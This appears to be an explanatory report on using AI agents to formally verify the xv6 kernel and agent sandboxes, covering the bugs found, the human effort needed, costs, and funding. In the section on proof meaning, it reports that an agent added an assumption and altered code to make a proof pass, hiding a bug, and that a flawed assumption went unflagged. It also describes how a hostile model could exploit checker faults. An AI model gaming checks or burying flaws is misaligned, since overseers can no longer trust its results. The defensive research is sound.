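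With an automated verifier, the operator has to trust the solver and the software that translates code into formulas, which are much larger than the core of a proof assistant. No single tool suits all code. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that bounded model checking works well for straightforward code, while data structures with many pointers need separation logic. AWS also combined several tools for its isolation engine.

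### What the xv6 proof covers

Kaashoek helped write xv6, which universities use to teach operating systems. It has processes, a file system and a scheduler, and runs on several cores at once. It was not designed for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs.

Their framework, MachCSL, starts from the official Sail model of RISC-V. They added models of memory shared by eight cores, a serial console, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power failures. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers every order in which the cores and devices might act, and has these consequences:

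- the kernel never breaks its own invariants;
- no program can corrupt the kernel's memory, whatever instructions it runs;
- the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment;
- the kernel never uses the hardware in a way that the model leaves undefined.

The proof about hostile programs is an induction over processor cycles. Its invariant is that the core is in unprivileged mode and can access only the program's own pages. In each cycle, either the invariant still holds or control passes to the kernel's handler. While proving this, the team found that an unprivileged program can put a RISC-V core to sleep. This does no harm because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but the invariant had to allow for a sleeping core.

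To handle several cores, the proof tracks which core or lock owns each piece of memory. Suppose two cores increment a shared counter, and each has to read it, add 1 and write it back. If both read 5, both write 6, and one increment is lost. In the proof, a lock owns the counter while no core holds the lock. A core that takes the lock also takes ownership of the counter, and has to return it when releasing the lock. Code may access only memory it owns, so the proof about the increment doesn't have to account for the other core.

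Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that if someone types a command that prints "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. The proof covers the kernel, the shell and the printing program together.

They then added a sandbox to xv6 that blocks six system calls, including those that open or delete files. Unverified programs inside it provably can't change the file system, except through files that were already open when they started. The programs can print anything, even a fake command prompt, so the theorem allows any console output until the next restart.

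An operator couldn't use this sandbox for agents as it stands. The modelled machine has no network card, and xv6 can't run Linux software. The proofs also don't establish noninterference, so one program might learn another's secrets, and they don't show that a program will keep making progress.

### The errors that the proof exposed

The team found eleven bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a search program that runs on it. It also found two errors in the Sail project's work.

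| Where | Errors | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 4 | Too many links to one file could crash the kernel; a failed write could leave data that later reverted |
| Processes and scheduling | 3 | A core could sleep through a wake-up; a kill request for process 0 would end some future process |
| Hardware setup | 2 | A core could run leftover instructions from an earlier program |
| Console | 1 | Two writers could overflow the output buffer |
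| Search program `grep` | 1 | A very long line silently ended the search |
| Sail's RISC-V model | 1 | One core could restore a page-table entry that another had just deleted |
| Sail's translation to Lean | 1 | The translated model computed parts of "and" and "or" that it should have skipped |

The leftover instructions and the restored page-table entry matter most for isolation, because both involve memory that has passed from one program to another. The developers had missed one of the processor setup bugs because they tested xv6 only on QEMU, a whole-machine emulator that starts with a different setting from the one in the RISC-V specification.

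Failed proofs exposed some bugs. For example, one function changed a process's record of its parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof lacked ownership of that record, so it couldn't justify the change.

The team's own hardware model had errors too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 tests to compare the model with QEMU, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk handled requests in order, while QEMU's sometimes reordered them. The team corrected the model and then repaired the driver's proof. Many of the discrepancies were harmless, but the disk error shows that agents can produce a valid proof about a machine that doesn't match the real one.

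### What people still had to do

The authors typed 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day, with a median length of 13 words. The agents ran for 2,153 hours. These counts are somewhat low because about 9% of the session records are lost. The authors paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, and they also paid to rent cloud computers. These costs exclude the authors' time, and the same work might cost more if the provider charged by the token.

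Most prompts simply asked for the next proof. The longer ones set out the design, a task the agents did badly. For the file system, their specifications described the exact contents of disk blocks and became too long and fragile to use. The researchers had them describe files and directories instead, and the agents could then finish the proofs. The agents also had trouble deciding which lock should own which data, but they were effective once a person had decided.

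Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The authors then threw the work away and started again with a more precise request, and three parts of the proof took three attempts. In another case, an agent was stuck for about two days before the authors had two other agents review its plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

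Both authors have long worked on verified systems, so the result may not carry over to less experienced teams. A company whose engineers know neither the kernel nor the logic would probably need much longer to notice that an agent was pursuing a hopeless plan.

### Other machine-written proofs

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that language models failed to prove the three-command seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof assistant. It proposes using a specially trained model that suggests one proof step at a time and a conventional program that repairs mistakes in each suggestion.

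*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), by contrast, reports that Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, got better results on whole Coq lemmas than specialised proof systems had. Programming agents can search a project for useful lemmas and run the checker themselves, which may explain part of the difference. The underlying models may also have been stronger.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a correctness proof that Claude Code wrote for one stage of a compiler. The researchers gave advice in plain language and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the proof themselves. *KVerus* (2026) presents a proof generator for Rust that works with Verus. The developers of CortenMM, a memory-management system, have merged changes from the KVerus project into their code.

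Agents can also write operating systems without proofs. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that built a complete one from written specifications. It starts and passes its functional tests, but nobody has shown that it is correct in other cases. As unverified code becomes easier to produce, the demand for verification could grow faster than the supply of proofs, even if proofs also become easier to write.

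### Why a model may write the proof but not decide what it means

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod therefore expect small checkers that contain no AI to provide real assurance even for software that AI has written. If the checker is sound, an operator could accept a proof even from the model that the sandbox is meant to confine.

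The checker can't determine whether T is the statement the operator wanted. Suppose T states that guests never share memory, but the definition of "guest" matches nothing in the system. T would then be easy to prove but would guarantee nothing about the system. Moon and Varshney encountered a milder case when a model wrote a rule about approved tools that applied to an empty list.

A model can also make a proof succeed by adding an assumption or changing the code. In the xv6 project, an agent that couldn't prove a function correct did both, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. Another theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this flaw in a long design document, but the authors learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete.

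To reduce these risks, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept each function's specification and proof in separate files, so it was clear that an agent working on a proof shouldn't edit the specification. They also used an automatic check that lists every assumption behind the final theorem. The specifications of individual functions need less scrutiny because the final theorem doesn't mention them and the whole proof fails if they don't fit together.

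People still have to review the final statement and the definitions it uses, where a mistake would do the most damage. For the theorem about the console, these come to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines of the Sail processor model. This is a lot to read, but far less than the 1.6 million lines of generated files and proof.

*Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how a Microsoft team turns the published standard for an encryption algorithm into a formal specification, then uses AI agents to help prove that Rust code meets it. No comparable standard defines what a sandbox for AI agents should guarantee, so someone has to write the specification from the operator's intentions.

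If the model may be hostile, the operator must also consider faults in the checker. The build tool for IronFleet once accepted every program because it misread the prover's output, and a hostile model could look for such a fault and exploit it. Checking the proof with a second, independently written proof assistant would make such an exploit harder. The translation to Lean shows that agents can do most of that work, and it exposed one of the Sail errors.

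### Keeping a proof valid as code changes

A verified kernel needs new proofs whenever its developers fix a bug or add a feature. The xv6 proof is an extreme case because it concerns the compiled bytes. One new line of C can move addresses throughout the kernel and invalidate proofs about functions that nobody edited. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would have been willing to repair all the broken proofs after each compilation.

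The agents made 26 such updates. The authors could time 25 of them, and the median took 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new code added a check, which changed the specification as well as the addresses. The 25 updates took only 1.8% of the agents' time.

Updates to the Sail model were also manageable. The fix for the page-table error took 10.9 hours, and two smaller changes took 1.7 and 0.8 hours. Changes to the kernel's guarantees were harder, because every proof that relied on the old guarantee might need revision. Working out the specifications for the "hello world" theorem took many attempts of about an hour each.

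These figures come from one small kernel over a few months, so they don't show how well agents would maintain a proof for ten years after its original authors left. Researchers have started to measure proof repair separately, for example with *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programs in Verus.

AWS has more experience changing verified software that is already in use. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes AuthV2, the engine that decides whether a request to AWS has permission. To add a feature, the developers can first prove that the new specification is compatible with the old one, then prove that the code meets the new one. They report changing the engine quickly and confidently since deploying it in 2024.

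The same project took four years, and most of the effort went into work other than the proof. A third went into specification, proof and code, a third into compilation, and a third into testing and validation. If language models had done all of the first third, two thirds of the work would have remained, although models might have helped with some of that too.

### Who could pay

Heiser argues that seL4's proof cost no more than traditional methods for high-assurance software, but that only a highly reusable product can justify the expense. If the shared layer costs F, n operators use it, and each spends a on its own drivers, configuration and policy, then each operator's share is

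F/n + a

Suppose F is $5 million and a is $100,000. A single operator would pay $5.1 million, while 100 operators sharing F would pay $150,000 each. An isolation layer suits cost sharing because its proof still holds when the agent or language model changes. Changing the processor often requires a new proof, so operators would save most by agreeing on a few types of hardware.

A large cloud company can alone pay for a layer. AWS spreads the cost of its isolation engine over all its Graviton5 customers, most of whom would want their data kept separate even if they never ran an agent. AI companies also have a direct interest, since escapes have already interrupted OpenAI's training. But a verified kernel wouldn't have prevented those escapes, so a company may reasonably spend first on configuration and the services its agents can reach.

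Public money could pay for the parts that no single company wants to fund. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe a market failure in which vendors gain by releasing products quickly, while most of the risk falls on users and society. They suggest that technology companies, charitable donors and research agencies such as DARPA and the UK's ARIA jointly fund the shared specifications they propose. Verifying a single kernel takes much less money. The US National Science Foundation supported the xv6 proof, with gifts from Amazon and Google.

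Verification experts may be harder to find than funding. According to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, companies offer verification researchers many times an academic salary, and universities are losing the people who would train the next generation. Language models reduce the number of experts needed to write proofs, but someone still has to judge whether the final theorem describes a safe sandbox.
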